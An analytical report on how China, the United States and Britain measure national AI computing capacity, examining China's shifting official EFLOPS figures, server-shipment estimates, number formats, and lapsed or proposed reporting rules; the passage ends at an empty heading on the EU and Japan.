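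The NDA used another basis in the same quarter. It reported a total of 215.5 EFLOPS in March 2025 for China's eight national computing hubs, the regions where the government wants data centres to cluster. People's Posts and Telecommunications News gives the AI share as 80.8 per cent, or 174 EFLOPS. That is almost twice the old national AI figure of 90 EFLOPS and less than a quarter of the new one. A year later, CGTN reported that the hubs held over 80 per cent of the national 1,882 EFLOPS. If all these numbers were comparable, AI capacity outside the hubs would have fallen from 574 EFLOPS to 376 or less while China was rapidly building data centres. The 2025 hub figure must have used a different format, a smaller area or an older register.

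The most likely explanation is that the new format and wider coverage were introduced together, while real growth added some tens of EFLOPS. The published evidence isn't enough to divide the 658 EFLOPS among format, coverage and growth. Comparing December 2024 with December 2025 gives 17.7-fold growth, which is mostly an artefact, so March 2025 is a safer starting point.

### Checking the series against itself

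MIIT has published no figure for September 2025 in this series, but it said that the 2,592 EFLOPS of September 2026 was 146 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about 1,054 EFLOPS for September 2025 (2,592 divided by 2.46). The quarterly increases below use this implied figure.

| Quarter | Increase in AI capacity, EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 40 |
| July to September 2025 | about 266 |
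| October to December 2025 | about 536 |
| January to March 2026 | 292 |
| April to June 2026 | 303 |
| July to September 2026 | 407 |

Growth in the official figure in the last quarter of 2025 was about twice that in the quarter before or after. Companies may have finished many projects before the end of the year, and the yearly survey may also have added centres that already existed. A difference between the agencies is a weaker explanation. The September figure came from MIIT and the December one from the NDA, but both agencies reported 1,882 EFLOPS three months later.

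The number of data-centre racks rose quickly in the same period, from 10.85 million in June 2025 to 13.73 million in December. The increase could reflect new construction, but it could also reflect existing racks being added to the register. Huanqiu reported that when MIIT announced the 788 EFLOPS figure in August 2025, it also announced that ten provincial platforms had just joined its national computing platform.

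The July 2026 figure is out of line with MIIT's June and September figures. If it is right, capacity grew by at least 265 EFLOPS in July and by no more than 142 in August and September combined. Steady growth from June to September would have given about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July, some 130 below the published figure. The July figure could still be correct, because large projects can add a lot of capacity at once, but growth rates are better calculated from the June and September figures alone.

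NDA head Liu Liehong put China's total for all computing at more than 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Subtracting the 2,592 EFLOPS for AI leaves about 500 for general-purpose computing and supercomputers, compared with 190 at the end of 2024. Ordinary server capacity is unlikely to have grown that fast, so the agencies have probably changed the basis for these figures too.

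Officials kept using the old basis for some time. People's Daily reported from the August 2025 conference that China's total computing power was growing at about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, 280 EFLOPS would grow to 364 by the end of 2025, less than half the AI capacity that Xiong announced at the same event.

### Which chips and data centres are in it?

The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by MIIT and five other government bodies in 2023, comes closest to an official definition. It defines computing power as the ability of data-centre servers to process data and output results, measured in FLOPS. The national total is the sum of general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing power. Intelligent computing power comes from GPUs and other accelerators, including FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and ASICs (chips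 built for one kind of task). By this definition, a data-centre graphics card that renders video games might count as AI capacity.

The plan does not state a number format, but it equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, which implies FP32. Tianhe-2A has a peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS in FP64, so five of them reach about 0.5 EFLOPS in FP64 and one EFLOPS in FP32. An older glossary, the Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, uses the same comparison and specifies FP32 in its formula for computing efficiency.

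Some local governments had already adopted a separate number format for each type of computing. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* set 2025 targets of 14 EFLOPS for general-purpose computing in FP32, 25 for AI in FP16 and 2 for supercomputing in FP64. Stating the targets separately is clearest because their sum, 41 EFLOPS, mixes three kinds of operation and so has no physical meaning.

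MIIT's announcements also don't state whether the AI figure uses dense or sparse rates. An operator with H100s could enter the dense rate of 989 TFLOPS per chip or the sparse rate of 1,979 on Nvidia's product page. If many operators chose the higher number, the national total could be too high by up to a factor of two. There is no evidence that they did, but a register that collects numbers from thousands of sites needs a written rule on which rate to use.

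**Who reports.** Companies that run data centres report their own figures. In Shanghai, the city's economic commission passes on MIIT's instructions, and each company enters its centres in the online register. The notice for the 2024 survey, dated 6 January 2025, set a deadline of 13 January and made no exception for private firms. It is unknown whether large internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance register all the capacity they own.

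The survey covers only centres with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kW each, or 250 kW in all. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, so a site just under the limit could hold about 200 of these chips, or 0.2 EFLOPS. A thousand such sites would provide 200 EFLOPS, about 8 per cent of the September 2026 figure. Leaving out small sites therefore causes only a modest undercount, unless China has many more than a thousand of them running AI chips.

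Nothing published confirms that China's EFLOPS figure leaves out unfinished centres, although the definition in the 2023 plan, which refers to servers, suggests that it should. Officials apply the phrase "in use" (在用) to racks. Huanqiu's account of Xiong's speech gives 10.85 million racks in use and 788 EFLOPS of AI capacity, but does not describe the AI capacity as in use. The 2023 survey had separate forms for centres in use, under construction and planned, so the government could tell them apart.

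Data-centre operators update their entries in the register, so they can remove chips they have scrapped. No published rule defines when an old or broken chip stops counting.

Chinese national statistics normally leave out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The compute figures probably do too, but the announcements don't confirm it. Shanghai's survey covers computing centres in the city, wherever the owner is based. If other provinces do the same, the national total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent or own abroad.

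MIIT surveys data centres once a year but publishes a national figure every quarter, and it hasn't explained how it updates the figure between surveys. Xie Cun, the MIIT official in charge of communications networks, said in July 2026 that the ministry was building an automated monitoring system for computing facilities. The NDA's own monitoring platform had connected about 72 per cent of national AI capacity by March 2026, according to CGTN. UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) reports that a separate "computing power internet" platform had gathered only 362 EFLOPS by September.

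**Auditing.** No public document describes an audit of the EFLOPS that companies report. Inspectors do visit some sites to check electricity use against legal limits. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) includes computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks in these yearly inspections. An inspector could estimate the number of chips from the power draw, but this isn't part of the inspection.

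China's Statistics Law allows fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in serious cases for companies that supply untrue data, as quoted in the National Bureau of Statistics' *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), which sets the rules for the bureau's survey of the digital economy. Shanghai's notice for the compute survey cites only an MIIT circular, so it is unclear whether the same penalties apply there. Even if they do, the maximum fine is less than the price of one server full of top AI chips.

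### Standard racks

A standard rack is a unit of electrical capacity equal to 2.5 kW, so a cabinet that can draw 10 kW counts as four standard racks. The 13.73 million standard racks in use at the end of 2025 therefore equal about 34 GW of electrical capacity for computing equipment, including ordinary web servers and storage as well as AI chips.

Rack counts and EFLOPS measure different things, and the ratio between them varies widely by location. In 2025 Shanxi province had 514,000 racks and 32 EFLOPS of AI capacity, or 0.06 PFLOPS per rack. The Qingyang cluster in Gansu had 31,000 racks and more than 50 EFLOPS, or 1.6 PFLOPS per rack, 26 times as much.

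Qingyang's figure of 50 EFLOPS is only just possible. Its racks could supply 77.5 MW, and H100 servers with that much compute would need about 63 MW. Less efficient chips would need more power than the racks could supply. Qingyang may have some very efficient hardware, but its figure might also use sparse or 8-bit rates, or include capacity still under construction.

Officials also publish an occupancy rate (上架率), which was 71.4 per cent nationwide in June 2026. Beijing Municipal Government defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total number. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) translates it as the "rack utilization rate", which is misleading because it doesn't measure how much the chips in those racks are used. A full rack of idle servers raises the rate as much as a full rack of busy ones.

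### The 2023 action plan and local incentives

MIIT's October 2023 action plan set national targets for each year to 2025. The table compares them with the results the agencies later announced on the same basis.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power, target | 220 EFLOPS | 260 EFLOPS | 300 EFLOPS |
| Total computing power, reported | 230 EFLOPS | 280 EFLOPS | |
| AI share, target | 25% | 30% | 35% |
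| AI share, reported | | 32% | |
| AI capacity implied by the targets | 55 EFLOPS | 78 EFLOPS | 105 EFLOPS |
| AI computing centres, target | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| AI computing centres, reported | 60 | | |

China beat these targets comfortably, and some were very easy to meet. CAICT counted 60 AI computing centres at the end of 2023, less than three months after the plan set a target of 50 by 2025. Either the planners did not know how many centres existed, or the two counts used different definitions of a centre.

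The targets also confirm the break in the series. The planners expected about 105 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025, but MIIT announced seven times as much for March of that year. An outside forecast was also far lower than MIIT's figure. Huanqiu's *算力布局加速,多家公司盈利持续提升* reports that in 2024 the consultancy CCID predicted a national total of just over 360 EFLOPS in 2026, with AI and supercomputing making up 40 per cent. Their share would be about 144 EFLOPS. Planners and consultants could both have underestimated growth, but they are unlikely to have missed an eightfold increase in a single quarter.

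Local governments copied the approach. Beijing aimed for 45 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2025, and Jiangsu and Hebei also set targets. Beijing's and Shenzhen's AI targets add up to 70 EFLOPS, two-thirds of what the national plan implied, though Shenzhen counted in FP16. *国产算力G端篇* (Miao, 2024), a stockbroker's report, estimated that local governments would build 107 EFLOPS in 2025, more than three times the 31.6 that the three state telecom companies planned for 2024. Brokers have a reason to be optimistic about the industries they cover, so this figure is best read as a sign of how ambitious the local plans were.

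The plan gives local officials several reasons to care about the numbers. It encourages them to put more money into computing projects and to help projects raise funds from investors. It promises regular publication of a national index of computing, network and storage capacity. It also calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in places where fewer than half of the racks are occupied, which gives officials who want to build more an incentive to fill existing racks, or at least to report them as full.

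All of this rewards capacity on paper or in a building, and none of the 2023 targets for computing power measures how much work the chips do. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that use of AI centres varied widely and was a particular concern at those built by local governments or state investors. Officials could raise their reported EFLOPS by buying weak chips, choosing a generous number format or counting a project early. There is no direct evidence that they have done so, but the incentives all favour a higher figure and there is no public check against overstatement.

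### The 2030 target

MIIT's new five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030, ServerNews reports. That is 3.8 times the September 2026 figure and implies growth of about 37 per cent a year, compared with 146 per cent in the year to September. The plan also projects clusters of 100,000 accelerators or more and 3.7 trillion yuan (about $530 billion) of spending on information infrastructure as a whole.

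China could nearly meet the target without building any faster than it does now, as long as operators don't retire many old chips. It added 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026. If it added the same amount in each of the 17 quarters left until the end of 2030, it would reach about 9,500 EFLOPS. IDC forecasts 10,524 EFLOPS for 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

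The unit may be a bigger problem than the pace. Interfax reports that Liu Wenqiang, a vice-president of the research centre CCID, expects 85 per cent of China's AI computing to go to inference by 2030. FP16 rates are a poor guide to inference speed. If MIIT measures its 9,800 EFLOPS target in FP16, as it does its current figures, replacing Ascend 910Cs one for one with the newer 950DT will move the country further from the target.

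## Why do server-shipment estimates give different numbers for China?

Analysts can also estimate a country's AI capacity by multiplying market researchers' counts of the AI servers shipped there by the speed of a typical server. For the end of 2024, MIIT's figure for China was 90 EFLOPS, while two estimates based on server shipments were 526 and 725.3 EFLOPS.

The two estimates probably use different number formats, but converting both to FP16 makes the smaller one the larger and still leaves a gap. They seem to assume different speeds for a typical server. The difference between these estimates and MIIT's figure is harder to explain, but almost all of it is in AI servers. All three sources give similar figures for ordinary servers.

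### CAICT's method

The most detailed shipment estimate comes from CAICT, MIIT's own research institute. Its blue book of January 2025 calculates China's AI capacity at the end of 2023 as a sum over six years:

AI capacity = (s₂₀₁₈ × a₂₀₁₈) + (s₂₀₁₉ × a₂₀₁₉) + … + (s₂₀₂₃ × a₂₀₂₃)

Here s is the number of AI servers shipped in a year, and a is the average performance of an AI server that year. CAICT counts any server with GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs, whether the buyer trains models on it or only runs them. It takes its shipment figures from IDC, Gartner, TrendForce and other market researchers.

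CAICT rates the AI servers in FP16, then converts the result to FP32 so it can add them to ordinary servers, which it rates in FP32, and supercomputers, which it converts from FP64. The blue book doesn't give the yearly averages or the conversion factor.

| End of 2023 | Shipped since 2018 | EFLOPS, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 1.14 million | 289.4 |
| Ordinary servers | 21.9 million | 140.4 |
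| Supercomputers | | 5.1 |
| CAICT's total | | 434.9 |
| MIIT's total for data centres | | 230 |

### Lifetimes, idle servers and re-exports

CAICT counts every server at full speed for six years and then drops it. This cutoff matters little for AI servers because most of them are recent. CAICT's 2021 figures imply that China had about 56 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2020. Even if every server bought before 2021 were excluded, at least 233 of the 289 EFLOPS would remain.

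Six years may even be too short for ordinary servers. The blue book quotes the NDA's count of more than 25 million servers in use in Chinese data centres at the end of 2023, but manufacturers shipped only about 23 million servers of all kinds in the previous six years.

The formula counts a server from the year it ships, even if it sits idle in a warehouse or in an AI centre without customers. *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), a yearly assessment of China's AI computing by IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, notes that use of some AI centres had fallen short of expectations.

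The formula also has no term for servers that leave the country. CAICT seems to count a server where its buyer is. It assigns 91 per cent of the compute to eastern provinces, although the government has spent years steering data centres inland, and it explains Beijing's lead by the number of internet companies there. If so, a server that a Beijing company buys and later moves abroad would stay in China's total for the full six years. Servers that the company buys through a foreign subsidiary would probably never enter the total.

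Counting servers by their manufacturer's country, rather than by where they are sold, would greatly overstate China's compute. Inspur had 22 per cent of the world market for AI servers in 2023, and CAICT puts that market at $47 billion. If the share is by revenue, Inspur alone sold about $10.3 billion of AI servers, more than the whole Chinese market of $9.4 billion. CAICT appears to avoid this mistake, since it tracks factory output as a separate indicator.

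### How strong is the average server?

Dividing 289.4 EFLOPS by 1.14 million servers gives about 254 TFLOPS per server in FP32. If CAICT calculated FP32 performance as half of FP16 performance, the average server would have 508 TFLOPS in FP16, about as much as 1.6 A100s. A server with eight A100s has 2,496 TFLOPS in FP16, and one with eight H100s has 7,912, nearly 16 times the average in the count.

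The low average also helps determine CAICT's conversion factor. If CAICT had used true FP32 rates, an average of 254 TFLOPS per server would equal 13 A100s, which is implausible for a stock that includes machines from 2018, before the A100 existed. CAICT must have used a factor close to two.

Old machines explain only part of why the average server is so weak. CAICT reports that AI capacity grew by 62 per cent in 2023, or about 111 EFLOPS, and that manufacturers shipped 330,000 AI servers that year. Each new server therefore added about 336 TFLOPS in FP32, or slightly more allowing for retired machines. In FP16, that is still only equivalent to about two A100s.

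Most of these machines can't be the eight-chip servers that developers use to train large models. Many probably hold a few modest cards and do inference, running trained models for tasks such as image recognition. IDC and Inspur estimate that inference made up 65 per cent of the workload on Chinese AI servers in 2024.

Prices support the same conclusion. According to a Chinese study of the server industry reported by UDN, a Taiwanese news site, buyers in China paid 253 billion yuan for 761,000 AI servers in 2025. The average price of 332,000 yuan (about $46,000) is low for a machine that is supposed to hold several leading chips.

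### Three figures for 2024

The estimate of 526 EFLOPS comes from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan and appears in a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing. The company seeking the listing, a Chinese maker of AI servers, paid Frost & Sullivan 600,000 yuan (about $84,000) for the market report. The prospectus doesn't give the number format for the estimate.

However, Frost & Sullivan's figures for 2023 are CAICT's. Both sources give 434.9 EFLOPS for all computing in China and 1,397 for the world. Frost & Sullivan's AI figure for China, 294.5, equals CAICT's 289.4 plus its 5.1 for supercomputers. The series is therefore almost certainly in FP32, and it isn't independent evidence for the years up to 2023.

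IDC and Inspur put China's AI capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024. They multiply the sales in IDC's half-yearly survey of accelerated servers by the FP16 performance of the cards inside. They use FP64 for ordinary servers, so the AI and ordinary-server totals can't be added together.

The table doubles the FP32 figures to put all three in FP16.

| End of 2024 | AI capacity as published, EFLOPS | Format | In FP16, EFLOPS |
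|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | 90 | FP32 | 180 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 526 | not stated, probably FP32 | 1,052 |
| IDC and Inspur | 725.3 | FP16 | 725 |

Frost & Sullivan's figure is more than a quarter smaller than IDC's before conversion but 45 per cent larger once both are in FP16. CAICT's own figures also look smaller than IDC's but exceed them in FP16, by 34 per cent for 2021, 37 per cent for 2022 and 39 per cent for 2023. Such a steady ratio suggests that CAICT and IDC work from similar sales data but disagree about the performance of a typical server. Their growth estimates for 2023 are close, at 62 per cent for CAICT and 60 per cent for IDC.

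MIIT's figure for AI compute is far below those of Frost & Sullivan and IDC. Subtracting AI from MIIT's total for 2024 leaves 190 EFLOPS in FP32. Frost & Sullivan estimates 170 EFLOPS for ordinary servers, and IDC estimates 71.5 EFLOPS in FP64, or about 143 in FP32. These three figures differ by a third at most, while the three AI figures differ by a factor of nearly six, so ordinary servers don't explain the gap.

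One possible cause is that sales data include AI servers in small sites, company machine rooms and universities, while the ministry's survey covered only data centres with more than 100 standard racks. But it is hard to believe that five-sixths of China's AI compute was outside those data centres.

The other possible explanation for the gap is the rate that operators reported for each chip. Frost & Sullivan's FP16 estimate is 11.7 times MIIT's 90 EFLOPS, and IDC's is 8.1 times. If operators reported a mix of true FP32 and TF32 rates, MIIT could have counted nearly all the same servers and still arrived at 90 EFLOPS. Such a mix could also explain the jump in the official series in early 2025.

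### Did CAICT and MIIT agree in June 2025?

CAICT's next edition seems to close the gap with MIIT. It put China's AI capacity at 782 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to the Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (etnet, 2026), while MIIT's figure for the same date was 788.

The two figures probably match by coincidence, because CAICT appears to use FP32 while MIIT used FP16. CAICT also reported that AI capacity had grown by 96 per cent in a year, so it was about 399 EFLOPS in June 2024. That is consistent with growth from 289.4 EFLOPS in FP32 six months earlier. If the new figures were in FP16, the 399 would equal only about 200 in FP32, and China would have lost nearly a third of its AI capacity in half a year. Unless CAICT revised its earlier figures, it must still be using FP32, and its 782 EFLOPS would be about 1,564 in FP16, twice MIIT's figure.

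There is some reason for doubt, since 1,564 EFLOPS would also exceed IDC's current figure for the end of 2025. A reader should at least not take the closeness of 782 and 788 as two methods confirming each other.

Figures can also differ because of their dates. UDN reports CAICT's total for all computing, 962 EFLOPS, as the figure for 2025, but CAICT's count runs only to June 2025. Capacity was growing by 73 per cent a year, so six months make a difference of about 30 per cent.

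### IDC's forecasts

IDC and Inspur have raised their forecasts with each of the last two editions.

| Edition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2023 | | | 1,117.4 | | |
| Early 2025 | 1,037.3 | 1,460.3 | 2,019.9 | 2,781.9 | |
| September 2026 | about 1,371 | 2,576.5 | | | 10,524.3 |

All figures are in EFLOPS. The 2023 forecast comes from IDC's earlier edition with Inspur, and the latest forecasts come from China Science Daily's report on the launch. The 2025 figure in the last row is derived from IDC's forecast that capacity will grow by 87.9 per cent in 2026.

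IDC's summary of the 2026 edition presents the change as a rise in expected yearly growth from 46.2 to 50.3 per cent. That understates the change, because IDC also raised its starting figure, for 2025, by about a third. It raised its forecast for 2026 by three-quarters in a year and a half. The new forecast also implies uneven growth, with a rate of about 42 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030, less than half the rate for 2026 alone.

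Inspur, which CAICT ranks first among sellers of AI servers both in China and worldwide, has a commercial interest in these numbers. A forecast that the country's capacity will quadruple by 2030 gives customers a reason to order more servers. So far, though, the forecasts have been too low. The 2023 edition projected 1,117 EFLOPS for 2027, and by IDC's current estimate China passed that level two years early. Inspur's interest is a better reason to be careful with the 2030 figure, which nobody can check yet, than with the series for past years.

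The official figures have overtaken IDC's. The NDA reported 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, 16 per cent more than IDC's 1,371. A year earlier, IDC's figure was eight times MIIT's as published, or four times after conversion to FP16. MIIT's 2,592 for September 2026 is above what IDC expects for the end of that year. Server sales can't explain this reversal, so it is further evidence that the official count changed its basis.

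### Shares by country

CAICT applies its shipment formula to the whole world, which allows a rare comparison of countries by a single method. The 2021 figures come from CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), in CSET's English translation, and the 2023 figures come from the blue book.

| Share of world capacity | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2021 | 45% | 28% |
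| AI, 2023 | 33% | 43% |
| All computing, 2021 | 33% | 34% |
| All computing, 2023 | 31% | 41% |

The United States overtook China in AI computing capacity between 2021 and 2023, even though China's capacity nearly tripled. CAICT's world totals for AI were 232 EFLOPS in 2021 and 875 in 2023, both in FP32. China therefore went from about 104 to 289 EFLOPS, while the United States went from about 65 to 376, nearly six times as much.

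China's share has fallen further since. etnet gives CAICT's world total for AI in June 2025 as 3,846 EFLOPS, so China's 782 was about 20 per cent. CAICT put China's share of all computing at 21 per cent. Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) reports that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, also put China at 21 per cent in September 2026, and the United States at 46 per cent. Wu's figure for China may be CAICT's, which was more than a year old by then.

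### Why counting servers can flatter China

The accuracy of a shipment estimate depends on the figure used for average performance per server. If an analyst uses a world average for a country that buys weaker machines, the total will be too high. CAICT doesn't say whether it has a separate average for China, but its 2023 figures allow a test. In the table, compute added is the growth in CAICT's AI total during the year.

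| 2023 | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers shipped | 330,000 | 850,000 |
| Spending on them | $9.4 billion | $37.6 billion |
| Spending per server | $28,500 | $44,200 |
| Compute added, FP32 | 111 EFLOPS | 310 EFLOPS |
| Compute added per server | 336 TFLOPS | 365 TFLOPS |

Chinese buyers paid about 36 per cent less per server than buyers elsewhere, yet CAICT's numbers imply that their servers had only 8 per cent less compute. Chinese buyers may have got more compute for their money, for instance by buying cheaper cards with little memory, but it seems more likely that the average overstates the compute of Chinese servers. This comparison is rough because CAICT took the unit and spending figures from different market researchers, who may define an AI server differently.

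Spending in earlier years raises the same suspicion. Frost & Sullivan put China's share of world revenue from AI computing equipment at 27 to 33 per cent in each year from 2020 to 2022. CAICT put China's share of AI capacity in 2021 at 45 per cent, well above that range.

If the whole stock of Chinese servers were weaker than others in proportion to their price, China's AI capacity at the end of 2023 would be about 203 EFLOPS instead of 289. Its share of the world total would drop from 33 to about 26 per cent, and the American share would rise from 43 to about 48 per cent. Estimates that start from chips, such as Epoch AI's, don't need a figure for the average server.

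Correct averages would remove this error, but CAICT's total would still not reflect how the chips are connected. Sixteen typical Chinese AI servers add as much FP16 compute to it as one server with eight H100s. The eight H100s are in one machine with fast links between them, while the sixteen servers may be in sixteen different cities.

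## What do other governments publish?

China is the only government with a large AI programme that regularly publishes a total for the AI compute in its country. The United States estimates how much electricity its data centres use. Promoters of public supercomputers in Britain and the European Union advertise them in "AI exaflops", a loose unit that usually gives a number four times the dense FP16 rate. Japan reports FP16 performance, South Korea and India count GPUs, Canada announces a budget, and the Gulf states plan in gigawatts. Most of these figures are for purchases or targets, and few cover machines owned by private companies.

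### The American reporting rule that lapsed

The United States came close to having a register of its largest AI clusters in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

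A cluster counted if its machines were connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical maximum was above 10^20 operations per second, or 100 EFLOPS, "for AI training, without sparsity". BIS therefore ruled out sparse figures, while China's announcements do not. But BIS did not specify a number format, because the threshold covered "integer or floating-point operations" of any length. An owner needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold in FP16, but only 51,000 in FP8, so a company with 70,000 could have argued, by counting in FP16, that it had nothing to report. For B200s, the threshold was about 44,000 chips in FP16 and 22,000 in FP8.

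Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have produced a national total. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, so it would have seen only the very largest machines. The reporting requirement also covered the foreign branches of American companies, so the reports would have mixed clusters in the United States with clusters abroad. Companies' answers would have been confidential under the Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on.

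BIS collected some data through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning the kind of model the order covered. The quarterly reports never began. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

### Electricity statistics in the United States

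American official statistics on data centres measure energy. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. The agency plans to run the survey in 2027 and publish only aggregate results. Its notice doesn't list the questions or state whether answering is compulsory.

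The questions may go beyond electricity. In March 2026 the EIA started three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state and around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies to ask about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics and "server metrics" (EIA 2026). If the national form asked for the number and model of each site's accelerators, the EIA could quickly calculate an exaflops total, but the proposal doesn't commit it to asking for them.

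On 1 December 2026, Congress passed an affordability and jobs bill that requires the EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, an existing energy return, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A separate pending bill would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental impact every year, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains. Neither bill would give the government a count of operations per second.

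For now, the national figures for US data centre electricity use come from models. The most widely used is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Its estimate for 2023, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), is 176 TWh, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. The laboratory's newest edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8 per cent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

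Smith and colleagues multiply shipments of computing equipment by the yearly electricity use of each type of device, then add cooling. CAICT's method for China is similar, but it multiplies by performance instead of electricity use. An American total in exaflops could therefore be calculated from much the same shipment data. It would need a narrower definition of a data centre, or at least of the machines in it, because the laboratory's 2024 edition also included telecom sites and the server rooms of small businesses, as ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) notes.

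Another estimate shows how much these models depend on assumptions. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 very large American sites use 82 TWh a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. Without meter readings, the team multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of how hard the site runs. The average capacity was 39.9 MW, so all 403 sites would use about 141 TWh a year at full capacity. The published result implies that they run at 58 per cent of capacity on average. At 80 per cent, they would use 113 TWh.

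Electricity is as poor a guide to AI compute as China's rack counts. A megawatt of eight-H100 servers provides 0.79 EFLOPS of dense FP16, while a megawatt of web servers and disk drives provides almost none.

The other American figures are for public supercomputers. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* reprints the top of the June 2025 TOP500 list. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, the Energy Department's three largest machines, have a combined FP64 peak of 6.8 EFLOPS, about half that of Colossus, which belongs to one private company.

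### What is an "AI exaflop"?

The UK government publishes a total for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) puts the total at 21 "AI ExaFLOPS" in 2025 and sets a target of 420 by 2030, with more than £1 billion of investment. It defines an exaflop as a billion billion calculations per second but doesn't specify a number format or mention sparsity.

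The AIRR's main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. *Isambard-AI*, a paper by its designers (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and over 21 EFLOPS of 8-bit performance. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* repeats both numbers but labels the EFLOPS figure "AI performance" without giving the number format. A GH200 combines a CPU with the same type of GPU as the H100, so anyone can recalculate the total from NVIDIA's data sheet.

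| Format | One GH200, TFLOPS | 5,448 GH200s, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 21.6 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| FP16, sparse | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| FP16, dense | 990 | 5.4 |
| FP64 | 67 | 0.37 |

Isambard-AI's 21 AI exaflops is its sparse FP8 rate. FP8 and sparsity each double the figure, so Isambard-AI's dense FP16 rate is about 5.4 exaflops. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe the 21 exaflops as performance "for LLM training", which is generous for a figure that assumes sparsity.

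The roadmap illustrates the 21-exaflop figure with a billion people who each do one calculation per second on a pocket calculator. They would need 665 years to match one second of the AIRR's work, or 171 years if performance is measured in dense FP16.

The TOP500 list partly confirms the chip count. It lists Isambard-AI with 1,028,160 cores, and it counts 204 cores for each GH200 chip (72 processor cores and 132 GPU units). Dividing gives exactly 5,040, so the operators probably ran the Linpack test on 5,040 of the 5,448 advertised chips. This is good evidence that at least 92 per cent of the advertised chips exist and can work on one job.

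The government's figure for the AIRR is 21 exaflops, but Isambard-AI alone has 21.6. The AIRR also includes Dawn, a machine in Cambridge with around 1,000 Intel chips, and a University of Bristol news page gives a combined total of 23 exaflops. The government seems to have left Dawn out of its figure or lost its contribution in rounding.

### Britain's target for 2030

If the government keeps counting in sparse FP8, its target of 420 AI exaflops will equal 105 exaflops of dense FP16, or about 106,000 H100s. Nothing in the roadmap commits it to that format. If it switched to sparse FP4, the highest rate Nvidia lists for the B200, it could meet the target with about 23,000 B200s instead of 47,000.

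The target also includes cloud computing that the government plans to buy from companies, alongside dedicated supercomputers. Part of the 420 will therefore be rented, and a cloud company could count the same chips in its own total.

The roadmap acknowledges that public machines are a small share of Britain's compute. It measures capacity for the whole country in power, and forecasts a need for at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the data-centre capacity of 2025. Isambard-AI draws under 5 MW. A public resource twenty times its size and equally efficient would draw about 97 MW, or 1.6 per cent of the 6 GW. The British exaflop figure therefore measures what the state provides to researchers, and is a poor guide to the country's total compute.

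At the public machine's efficiency of more than 1 EFLOPS of dense FP16 per megawatt, the 6 GW in the national forecast would support about 6,500 EFLOPS, two-thirds of China's target for the same year. This isn't a prediction, because the 6 GW is what officials think the country will need, some of the power would go to cooling, and nobody knows which chips the sites would contain.

### The European Union and Japan

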